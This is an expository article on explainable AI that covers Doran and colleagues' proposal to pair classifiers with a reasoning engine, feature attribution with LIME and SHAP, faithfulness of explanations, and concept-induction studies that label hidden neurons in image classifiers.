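# Explainable AI systems that add a reasoning engine to explanation methods

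## The proposal to add a reasoning engine to explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the need for it comes from machine learning. A neural network learns to tell a truck from a bus by adjusting millions of internal numbers as it processes example pictures, not by following rules that someone wrote, and a person who later inspects those numbers will not find a reason among them. This may not matter in low-stakes uses, but someone who acts on a prediction that affects medical treatment or a job application may have to give reasons.

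Researchers do not agree on what counts as an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) argued that existing systems supply material for an explanation but leave the user to construct it. The paper proposed adding a reasoning engine, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules in explicit steps that it can list afterwards.

### Four kinds of system

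Doran and colleagues classify AI systems by what a user can learn from them about a decision. An opaque system gives the user an output without showing how it arose. A system may be opaque because a company licenses out closed-source software and keeps its workings secret, or because even a full inspection of the code would not reveal how the system gets from an input to its output.

An interpretable system lets the user study and understand the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs. In a regression model, for example, the user can compare the weights to see which inputs count for more. Interpretability in this sense depends on the user as well as the model, because following the mathematics takes technical knowledge. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network, which may learn its own features and transform them non-linearly.

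A comprehensible system emits symbols together with its output. These are usually words but can also be visualizations. For example, an image classifier that outputs "factory" might also emit the names of objects in the picture. The user can then use their own knowledge of factories to work out how the objects relate to the label. The system can still be opaque, since the user does not need to see its inner workings. Comprehensibility is a matter of degree because users find some symbols easier to understand than others.

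The paper illustrates the difference between comprehensible and interpretable systems with a doctor. Most patients do not know how a medical test works or how a doctor evaluates the result, so the doctor explains the diagnosis through a few high-level indicators from the tests, like a comprehensible system. With colleagues, the same doctor can explain the technical reasoning from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, like an interpretable system, and the colleagues can check whether the evidence supports it. Which kind of system is preferable depends on the user's background and purpose. Doran and colleagues add that a doctor may simplify or leave out worrying details for a patient's sake, and that an AI system's explanation need not be complete either.

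An explainable system, in the paper's strict sense, produces the whole line of reasoning from features of the input that a person can recognise to the decision, without needing a person to complete it. Doran and colleagues do not think that the rules in a decision tree (a flow chart of tests on the input, which an algorithm learns from data) meet this standard, because they believe such rules show how a system reaches a decision but not why. This exclusion is hard to apply, since a reasoning engine also uses rules. The content of the rules seems to be the workable difference. A decision tree may contain the test "feature 12 is above 0.4", while a reasoning engine would use statements that people hold true of the domain, such as "every truck is a vehicle".

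### The design

The last part of the paper sketches how to build an explainable system. A comprehensible model outputs its decision and a set of symbols. A reasoning engine then uses a knowledge base of stored facts and rules about a domain to find how the concepts behind the symbols are related. The engine deduces from these relations how the symbols bear on the decision, and this deduction is the explanation. Doran and colleagues present this as a diagram with a caption. They look for methods in neural-symbolic integration, research that joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules.

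The paper neither implements nor tests the design. Its only empirical part is a word count. Doran and colleagues searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for strings such as "explain" and "interpret". The cognitive science papers used these terms markedly more often, and the words around them differed between fields. The count supports the complaint that researchers mean different things by "explanation", but it does not show whether a reasoning engine would help. The first experiments that paired an image classifier with an ontology are separate work.

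Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics*, interpreted the design as an abstract imitation of how people pick out the features that matter to a decision. The paper itself does not claim that the engine would imitate people, although its ideas took shape at a seminar on "Human-Like Neural-Symbolic Computing".

### Extracting features from the input

The diagram does not show how a model should produce its symbols. One candidate is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Akrout and Steinbauer cite two widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, as tools the engine could use, though Doran and colleagues do not name any.

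LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without access to its insides. It begins by describing the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a picture. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the classifier on each copy and records the output. Copies close to the original receive more weight. Finally, LIME fits a small linear model g to these results, choosing the one that minimises

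L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted squared error between f and g on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of parts in g small. The weights in g are the explanation. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

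In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, such scores exposed a problem that the classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test set. LIME showed that its prediction for one message rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a word is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it.

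SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) puts the scoring on a firmer mathematical footing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form, in which a base value plus one score per feature approximates the model's output. They then set three conditions. The scores and the base value must add up exactly to the output for the input in question. A missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the score of that feature must not fall. Only one set of scores meets all three conditions, and it is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the worth of a joint effort among the participants. For feature i out of n features, the score is

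φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The quantity v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The score is the change in expected output when feature i becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

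In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work through a model small enough to check by hand. It has two features, each either 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is the last row, where both features are 1 and the output is 1. With nothing known, the expected output is the average of all four rows, 0.75. With only feature 1 known it is 1, with only feature 2 known it is 1.25, and with both known it is 1. For two features, each weight in the formula is ½, so the scores are

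φ(1) = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ(2) = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

The base value of 0.75 and the two scores correctly add up to 1. However, the table shows that whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. Feature 1 therefore determines the output by itself here but scores zero, while feature 2 makes no difference and receives all the credit. The scores are accurate as averages, but they mislead a user who reads them as showing which feature decided the case. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v and propose a replacement that draws on logic. Because the model is a constructed one, it proves that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

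Feature attribution has a more basic limit for the 2017 design because it scores inputs without naming them. A reasoning engine could use names that the inputs already have, such as "headache", but the scores for a photograph apply to patches of pixels, and someone still has to identify what each patch shows.

A concept detector fills this gap by attaching words to what happens inside a network. Doran and colleagues cite the example of *Network Dissection* (2017), a method by Bau and colleagues. It uses images in which people have marked the areas that show particular concepts, such as objects or textures. For each unit of the network, the method finds the image areas that activate the unit and compares them with the marked areas, dividing the size of the overlap by the total area they cover. If the overlap is greatest for "lamp" and passes a threshold, the method labels the unit "lamp".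 A system could then output the word "lamp" whenever a new picture activates the unit. The labels are limited to concepts marked in the images, so a unit that responds to any other concept will not get a proper label.

The labels also fit their units less closely than they appear to. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best examples in the original work overlap with their concept by no more than 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection match any unit. Its more serious objection is that overlap does not show that the unit plays the part of that concept in the network's prediction. For example, a unit may respond to lamps while the output depends on something else.

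### Reasoning from the features

The reasoning engine can run once the symbols exist. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes two components at the centre of machine reasoning: a knowledge base, which represents a domain in symbols that a machine can process, and a general-purpose engine that manipulates those symbols. The knowledge base may hold facts about the case at hand ("this picture contains a conveyor belt") and general rules ("every conveyor belt is a machine that moves goods"). It is often an ontology, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy and specifies how they relate, so that whatever is true of all vehicles is also true of trucks.

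The engine in the 2017 design uses deduction to derive what must follow from given facts and rules. It derives "this is a vehicle" from "every truck is a vehicle" and "this is a truck", then looks for further rules that apply to vehicles. Induction proposes a general rule that fits given examples, and the rule may be wrong even if every example is right.

The following example is an invented illustration. Doran and colleagues mention a picture with symbols for objects often seen in a factory, but they give no rules and carry out no deduction. Suppose that a classifier outputs "factory" for a picture and emits the symbols "conveyor belt", "welding robot" and "hard hat". The knowledge base holds four rules:

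1. Every conveyor belt is a machine that moves goods.
2. Every welding robot is a machine that makes goods.
3. A place with a machine that moves goods and a machine that makes goods has a production line.
4. A place with a production line is a factory.

The engine applies rule 1 to the conveyor belt and rule 2 to the welding robot. It now has both conditions of rule 3, which gives it a production line, and rule 4 takes it from there to a factory. The record of these steps is a proof tree:

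```
The place is a factory                       (rule 4)
└─ It has a production line                  (rule 3)
   ├─ It has a machine that moves goods      (rule 1)
   │  └─ conveyor belt                       (emitted symbol)
   └─ It has a machine that makes goods      (rule 2)
      └─ welding robot                       (emitted symbol)
```

A simple template can turn the tree into a sentence: the place is a factory because it has a production line, and it has a production line because it contains a conveyor belt and a welding robot. The sentence leaves out the hard hat because no rule uses it. A user who doubts the explanation can point to the exact step they reject, such as rule 4, which does not hold for a film set.

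### Leaving the explanation to the user

Without a reasoning engine, a comprehensible system leaves users to connect the symbols themselves. The main argument for the engine, made by Doran and colleagues, is that users with different background knowledge may then deduce different explanations of the same decision, which can be dangerous. In the factory example, an engineer might point to the welding robot, while a safety inspector might focus on the hard hat and conclude that the classifier recognises factories by protective clothing. Both would believe they understood the classifier, but they would expect different mistakes from it.

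Doran and colleagues offer no evidence of how far users diverge in practice, though the premise is plausible. A harder problem is that the people who write the knowledge base have background knowledge too. The engine gives every user the same explanation because those people have settled the rules in advance. Another team might write "a place where people wear hard hats is an industrial site", and the same symbols would then yield a different tree. The design does put the assumptions in writing, so others can read and correct them, which they can't do with a user's unstated intuition.

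The argument also fits poorly with the example of the doctor, who has good reason to give patients and colleagues different explanations. Different explanations seem harmless as long as they are compatible. The danger that Doran and colleagues describe arises when explanations conflict and nobody can determine which is right.

### Whether the deduction matches the cause

An explanation can be the same for all users and still be false. In the factory example, the classifier had already output "factory", and the engine only had to derive that label from the symbols. Its deduction may be consistent with the classifier's decision without being what caused it. The classifier may have relied on the hard hat, or on the grey light common in photographs of factories, and the proof tree would look the same in either case.

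An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the decision, rather than something that merely fits it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They note that an explanation can have either one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the system's real grounds, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst outcome.

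This risk is especially strong with a reasoning engine, because a deduction from sensible statements about the world is bound to look convincing. For the newsgroup classifier, a knowledge base about religion would have rules for words such as "God" and "scripture" but none for "Posting". Given a message with all three words, the engine would build a plausible argument from the subject matter and omit "Posting", the confounder that LIME exposed.

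A developer could check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by using erasure, one of the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. The tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation presents as important and sees whether the output changes. In the factory picture, the tester would blot out the conveyor belt and the welding robot. If the classifier still outputs "factory", the proof tree has probably missed what the decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement, including users' approval, as a measure of faithfulness because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation.

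The engine might also be able to justify a different answer. If the knowledge base contained a fifth rule, that a place with conveyor belts and hard hats is a warehouse, the engine could prove either "warehouse" or "factory" from the same three symbols, whichever was the output. Doran and colleagues do not discuss this case, or the case in which no chain of rules leads from the symbols to the decision.

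Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that any explanation simple enough to be useful will depart from the model on some inputs, and they call for graded measures to show where an explanation is faithful enough to rely on. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model. The factory proof tree ends at the same output as the classifier, but nothing in the design ensures that its steps match the classifier's.

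### Which part makes the decision

In the 2017 design, the network makes the decision and the reasoning engine explains it. A developer can also build a system in which the network only supplies the symbols and the engine makes the decision from them. If the engine in the example had produced the label "factory" this way, the proof tree would record how the label was produced, and no erasure test would be needed to connect the tree to the label.

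Both arrangements have precedents. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used rules to reach conclusions about infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a doctor could type WHY in response to a question, and MYCIN would display the rule it needed the answer to apply. HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier finding, or the reply "You said so" if the doctor had supplied it. These displays were faithful because they came from a record of the rules MYCIN had used, and Scott and colleagues saw no need for the program to imitate a human's reasoning. However, Čyras and colleagues report that early systems of this type showed the rules but not the general goals and strategy behind them. In the 1990s, other researchers tried to extract rules from neural networks that made the decisions themselves. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting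 Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned a set of rules into a network, trained it on examples and converted the result back into rules, such as "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold". They acknowledged that the extracted rules could leave out things the network did and add things it did not. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a network as a black box and grew a decision tree to match its answers. On four data sets, the tree agreed with the network in 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They called this agreement fidelity, and it measures only behaviour, since a tree could agree every time and still work differently. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, have since surveyed 132 extraction methods, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural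 Networks* (2026) repeats the caution that extracted rules often describe an approximation of a network's decisions and not its internal computation.

Even when the engine makes the decision, the explanation is incomplete, because the proof tree starts from symbols that a network produced. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that explanations from such systems are faithful to the explicit reasoning but do not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. The symbols may not even mean what their names suggest. If developers train a network on sets of three pictures of digits, guided only by the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third, the network can satisfy the rule by labelling every picture 0. Developers can guard against this by training the network on human labels for the symbols, but somebody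 has to supply those labels. Marra and colleagues also describe a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Because stopping is right in both cases, training may leave the network with a "red light" symbol that also covers pedestrians. The car would stop correctly every time, and each stop would follow from a valid deduction. The error would matter if a developer reused the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

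## An image classifier explained with an ontology

Derek Doran, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, also worked on early experiments that used an ontology to explain how a classifier categorises images. In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) wanted to improve on the rules that earlier methods extracted from neural networks, which are often too long and numerous for people to follow. Background knowledge can shorten them. Suppose a network outputs "park" for pictures with an oak and a bench or a maple and a bench. This takes two rules, but an ontology that classes oaks and maples as trees reduces them to one: a picture with a tree and a bench shows a park.

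### Reading a class expression

Sarker and colleagues wrote their knowledge base in description logic, a family of formal languages that underlies the standard language for ontologies on the web. In description logic, an individual is a particular thing, such as one image. A class is a set of individuals, such as Window, and a role is a relation between two individuals, such as "contains". The knowledge base holds facts about individuals, such as contains(image1, window1), and general statements, such as Road ⊑ Transitway, which means every road is a transitway.

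A class expression combines these names to describe a further class:

| Expression | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ¬C | everything that is not a C |
| C ⊓ D | everything that is both a C and a D |
| C ⊔ D | everything that is a C, a D or both |
| ∃contains.C | everything that contains at least one C |
| ∀contains.C | everything that contains nothing except Cs |

For example, ∃contains.(Window ⊔ Door) covers every image with a window or a door in it.

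### Searching for an expression

DL-Learner is a program that takes a knowledge base and two sets of individuals, the positive and negative examples. It searches for a class expression that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. This task is called concept induction.

Sarker and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski, which shows two sets of toy trains. Each train is an individual, and the role hasCar links it to its cars. The knowledge base records whether each car is open or closed, long or short, and what it carries. Given one set of trains as positive examples and the other as negative, DL-Learner returns

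∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short)

Every train in the first set has a car that is both closed and short, and no train in the second set has one.

*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) describes the search as a cycle of generating and testing. DL-Learner produces new candidates from an existing one, uses a separate reasoning program to find which examples each covers, keeps the best and repeats. For the trains, it might go from "has a car" to "has a closed car" and then to "has a car that is closed and short". It favors short expressions, and if it finds no perfect one, it normally returns the best approximations.

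### The warehouse test

For their main test, Sarker and colleagues took six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of about 20,000 images of scenes. Each image comes with a scene category and a list of the objects in it. The three positive examples had the category "outdoor warehouse" and the three negative examples "indoor warehouse". Sarker and colleagues kept these objects:

| Image | Objects |
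|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| Outdoor 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| Outdoor 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

The background knowledge came from the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which arranges about 25,000 common terms in a hierarchy. For each object word, Sarker and colleagues found the matching SUMO class or inserted a new one at a suitable place. They then made an individual for every object in every image. For the first image, they declared that road1 is a road and that the image contains road1, and did the same for the other objects. They did not record how many objects of each kind there were or whether something hid them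 from view.

DL-Learner returned ten expressions. Eight have the form ∃contains.C, where C is Window, Building, Road, Roadway, Transitway, LandTransitway, LandArea or SelfConnectedObject. The other two are ∀contains.¬Floor and ∀contains.¬Ceiling, which mean that the image contains no floor and no ceiling, respectively.

Window, Building, Road, Floor and Ceiling come from the object lists. Classes such as Transitway appear in none of the lists, so the reasoner has to derive them. For the first image, it starts from the facts that the image contains road1 and that road1 is a road. Road is below Transitway in the hierarchy, so the reasoner infers that ∃contains.Transitway covers the image. This extra step adds little in this test because all three outdoor images contain a road.

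SelfConnectedObject is a stranger result. SUMO defines it as an object that does not consist of two or more disconnected parts. Sarker and colleagues explain that roads fall under this class, which accounts for the outdoor images. But boxes and walls, which appear in the indoor images, also seem to fit the definition. The expression can separate the indoor images from the outdoor ones only if the hierarchy does not place boxes and walls under SelfConnectedObject.

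None of the ten expressions refers to goods or storage. The negative examples were also warehouses, so the expressions separate outdoor scenes from indoor ones. ∃contains.Road would cover any picture of a street.

### Four further tests

The second test used four pictures of workrooms as positive examples and eight of warehouses as negative ones. One of the expressions was ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct), which covers images with at least one durable good that is not a forest product. Durable goods in SUMO include furniture, machinery and appliances. Excluding forest products matters because one warehouse picture shows timber.

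For the third test, Sarker and colleagues swapped the two groups, and DL-Learner returned ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply). This means that a warehouse contains neither furniture nor industrial supplies, a class that includes machinery. The absence of furniture was not enough to separate the groups because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. If it did, a warehouse with shelves would not satisfy the expression, and DL-Learner would have to find a different explanation for the same pictures. The people who build an ontology therefore help to determine the explanation, as they would in the design by Doran and colleagues.

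In the fourth test, eight market pictures were the positive examples, and the warehouse and workroom pictures were the negative ones. DL-Learner returned ∃contains.SentientAgent, and all the market pictures do show people. One warehouse picture also shows a man driving a forklift, but the annotators had not listed him. Sarker and colleagues suggest that someone supervising a classifier could use such an explanation to notice that the software had missed the man and correct the decision.

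The fifth test compared four mountain pictures with the same pictures of warehouses and workrooms. The result was ∃contains.BodyOfWater, because every mountain picture in the sample happened to show a river or a lake. Sarker and colleagues point out that a supervisor could see from this expression where mistakes are likely, since a picture with water does not always show a mountain.

### What the expressions explain

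Sarker and colleagues treated the scene categories in ADE20K as if a trained network had produced them, and did not run a neural network in any of these tests. The tests therefore show that DL-Learner can find short expressions that separate groups of photographs. They do not show how a classifier tells the groups apart. DL-Learner would return the same expression for the mountain pictures whether a network had recognised them by the water or the peaks.

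The reasoning also differs from the design Doran and colleagues proposed, in which an engine deduces how the symbols bear on the decision. DL-Learner finds its explanation by induction and uses deduction only to check which examples the expression covers. SUMO has no rule that leads from a river to a mountain, so no proof tree ends in the category "mountain". The expression describes how one group of images differs from another rather than explaining a single decision, and a different comparison group may produce a different expression. Even with the groups fixed, ten expressions fit the six warehouse images, and the examples provide no basis for choosing among them.

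### A faster search

DL-Learner was too slow for larger-scale work. Sarker and Hitzler report that a single run could take over two hours and that explaining a network could require thousands of runs. Calls to the reasoning program, which had to check every candidate, took up most of the time.

Their alternative, Efficient Concept Induction from Instances (ECII), calls the reasoner only once. ECII first adds a limited number of compound classes to the ontology, and the reasoner then determines which individuals belong to which classes. ECII builds candidate expressions from small pieces and scores them by comparing lists of members. This is fast but misses some conclusions that a full reasoner would draw. ECII also considers far fewer expressions than DL-Learner could.

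Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on standard puzzles and on ADE20K. Accuracy in the table is the share of examples that are either positives the expression covers or negatives it excludes.

| Test | Statements in the ontology | DL-Learner | ECII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski's trains | 273 | 0.01 s, accuracy 1.000 | 0.05 s, accuracy 1.000 |
| ADE20K, smallest set | 4,714 | 577 s, accuracy 0.926 | 2 s, accuracy 0.416 |
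| ADE20K, settings of the 2017 tests | 7,300 | 983 s, accuracy 1.000 | 20.8 s, accuracy 0.673 |
| ADE20K, validation images | 12,193 | 4,500 s (time limit), accuracy 0.375 | 51 s, accuracy 0.937 |

On the 2017 tests, ECII was 47 times faster than DL-Learner but got about a third of the examples wrong. A full reasoner calculated its accuracy as 0.673, while ECII's own quick scoring gave 0.846. On the larger set, DL-Learner ran out of time and produced an expression meaning only that an image contains something, so even a rough answer was an improvement. Sarker and Hitzler had expected ECII to lose less accuracy on the smaller ontologies.

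### Labelling hidden neurons

In 2023 the same line of research moved on to a network that the researchers had trained. A hidden neuron is a unit inside the network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. *Network Dissection* can label these neurons only by using images in which people have outlined each object. Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image and can draw its labels from a much larger vocabulary.

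Dalal, Sarker and colleagues made a first attempt in January 2023, in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*. They trained a network to sort ADE20K images into ten kinds of scene and picked 29 of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. They used ECII to propose concepts for each neuron, then downloaded pictures of those concepts from Google Images. Eleven neurons were active for more than 90% of the pictures of their concepts, and ten for fewer than 1%. The high figures are hard to interpret without a test on pictures of other things, because a neuron active for every image would also score 100%.

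Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in a fuller study in August, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. They passed 1,370 images through a similar network, which classified 86% of its validation images correctly, and examined all 64 neurons. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples were images that produced at most 20%. The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

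For neuron 1, the highest activation was 10.90, so the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. ECII returned the label "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for that label, found 233 new pictures, and used 186 of them to check it. The neuron was active for 165 of these, or 88.7%, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found with it activated the neuron, regardless of how often other pictures did.

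They confirmed labels for 20 neurons by this standard. They then tested whether the remaining pictures of each label activated its neuron more strongly than other pictures did, and 19 labels passed. The label "building" failed, with 81% of building pictures activating the neuron against 73% of the others. Some labels that passed are also imprecise. In the first check, 96% of the pictures labeled "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, activated the neuron, but so did 85% of the others.

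Before these checks, every label had scored above 0.96 on coverage, the measure ECII uses to rank its expressions. Coverage is the share of positive and negative examples that an expression classifies correctly. The label "plank, casserole" scored 0.998, but fewer than 4% of new pictures of planks and casseroles activated its neuron. One likely reason for the high scores is that few images come close to a neuron's highest activation, so there are few positive examples. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that covered no images would score 0.99.

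The August study is inconsistent about what counts as active. Dalal and colleagues write that a picture had to reach 80% of the neuron's highest activation, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. They also report that 43 of the last 47 crosswalk pictures reached this level and that the average over all 47 was 4.17. Both figures can't be right, because the 43 pictures alone would bring the average to almost 8. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists matching percentages under "activation above zero", which fits the averages. The confirmed labels therefore rest on a much weaker response than the original wording suggests.

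### Comparison with other ways of labelling

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compares concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same network, GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the positive and negative examples. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to choose among 20,000 common English words. Concept induction produced 19 different labels that passed the statistical test, GPT-4 produced 12 and CLIP-Dissect produced 5.

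The order changes when neurons are counted. GPT-4 often gave several neurons the same label, and its labels passed on 25 neurons, compared with 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. Barua also reports in *Concept Induction Using LLMs* that people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand. Dalal and colleagues say the main advantage of concept induction is that people can inspect the logic that produces each label, whereas GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect are themselves opaque.

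### False alarms

A system that outputs "skyscraper" whenever a neuron is active can be wrong, because the neuron may also respond to other things. In their study of error margins, Dalal and colleagues measured how often this happens at several strengths of activation. The table gives the share of pictures without the labelled object that activated the neuron, or all the neurons in a group at once. The percentages in the headings are relative to the highest activation.

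| Label | Neurons | Above zero | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| central reservation | 43 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| buffet | 62 | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| skyscraper | 63 | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Requiring stronger activation reduces false alarms, and so does requiring several neurons to agree. All three neurons in the group were active above zero for 95.4% of skyscraper pictures, so requiring agreement at that cut-off missed few skyscrapers. The study doesn't report this figure for higher cut-offs, so it is unclear how many skyscrapers a stricter system would miss.

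The 12.4% for "buffet" is the share of pictures without a buffet that the neuron responds to, but Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and that the neuron detects all of them. It will also respond to about 123 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections will be wrong. A reasoning engine that treated each detection as a fact would then reason mostly from false information.

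The false-alarm rates also changed with the source of the pictures. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,050 ADE20K images after paying people to complete the object lists. The rate was significantly lower than on the Google pictures in 72 of 132 comparisons across labels and cut-offs, but for "buffet" at the 20% cut-off it doubled to 25.8%.

The information about a concept may be spread over many neurons. Dalal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of all 64 neurons together. It detected whether a concept was present with an average accuracy of about 92% across all 69 concepts that ECII had proposed, including those that failed as labels for single neurons. Researchers can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts that are mixed together in the activations.

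### A second collection of photographs

*Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) automated the procedure, used different scene categories for the classifier and obtained comparable results. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Ereshi Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, March 2026) applied it to another image collection, SUN2012. A different type of network, trained on ten kinds of scene, classified 92.7% of the validation images correctly. ECII then proposed labels for the 64 neurons of a late layer, as before.

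The study kept the 80% criterion, which measures the share of a label's pictures that activate the neuron, not how strongly they activate it. Sen Sarma and colleagues collected up to 100 Google pictures for each label and used four-fifths of them for this check. Labels for 32 neurons met the criterion, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test on the remaining fifth, about 20 pictures per label. The labels "cars", "plant" and "field" each failed the test for one neuron. Five of the 32 neurons fell below 80% on the remaining pictures.

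The level that counts as active again seems to be close to zero. For one neuron labeled "skyscraper", 51% of the pictures of other things counted as activating it, although their median activation was only 0.05. Neurons often activated for pictures that didn't match their labels. "Dishwasher" was among the best labels, yet its neuron was activated by 25% of other pictures as well as 96% of dishwasher pictures. For "fence", 78% of other pictures and 99% of fence pictures activated the neuron.

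There are also fewer concepts than neurons. Six of the 32 neurons are labelled "snowy_mountain" and a seventh is labelled "snow, mountain". Snowy mountains are one of the ten scenes the network learned to output. A neuron near the end of the network that responds to them may just reflect an almost complete decision, in which case citing it as the reason for the output "snowy mountain" would be circular. "Dishwasher" would be a better starting point for explaining the output "kitchen".

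### Agricultural images

Earlier work had shown that networks trained on photographs of plants could often classify an image from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels containing little or none of the plant, which suggests that they use the background. On one collection of crops and weeds, their accuracy was 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Ereshi Akkamahadevi, 2026) examines what the hidden neurons respond to in such patches.

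Lists of objects are of little use for a patch of soil, so Dalal and colleagues built the ontology from measurements of brightness, edges and texture. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class. An expression might cover all patches whose edge strength falls in a certain interval. The study covered five collections of images, four types of network, three depths within each network and five patch positions. The researchers went back to using DL-Learner and limited each run to 60 seconds.

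Dalal and colleagues used 70% of the images to find expressions and the other 30% to test them. An expression passed if the patches it covered activated the neuron significantly more than the other patches did, with a difference of at least medium size. This standard is stricter than the 80% criterion, which ignores how often other pictures activate a neuron. But the test images came from the same collections as the other 70%, so they were an easier test than new pictures from the web.

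Out of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached the statistical test and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all combinations. Many did not reach the test because DL-Learner found no usable expression. For one family of shape measurements, every expression it returned was Thing, the class that contains everything.

The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in deeper layers and 12.0% in the deepest. Edge measurements had the highest pass rate, 64.5%, but this may be partly because the researchers tested them only in the middle layers. They had followed advice from the language model Claude Sonnet on which measurements suited which layer. They tested one family of texture measurements at all three depths, which allows a fair comparison, and its pass rate also fell, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

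Networks that relied more on the background did not have more neurons that the measurements could describe. The pass rate was highest for sugarcane (40.5%), where the networks relied only moderately on the background, and lowest for cassava (19.2%), where they relied on it heavily. An interval of edge strength is also a less familiar concept than a crosswalk, so a reasoning engine would need further rules to turn it into a reason that a farmer could recognise.

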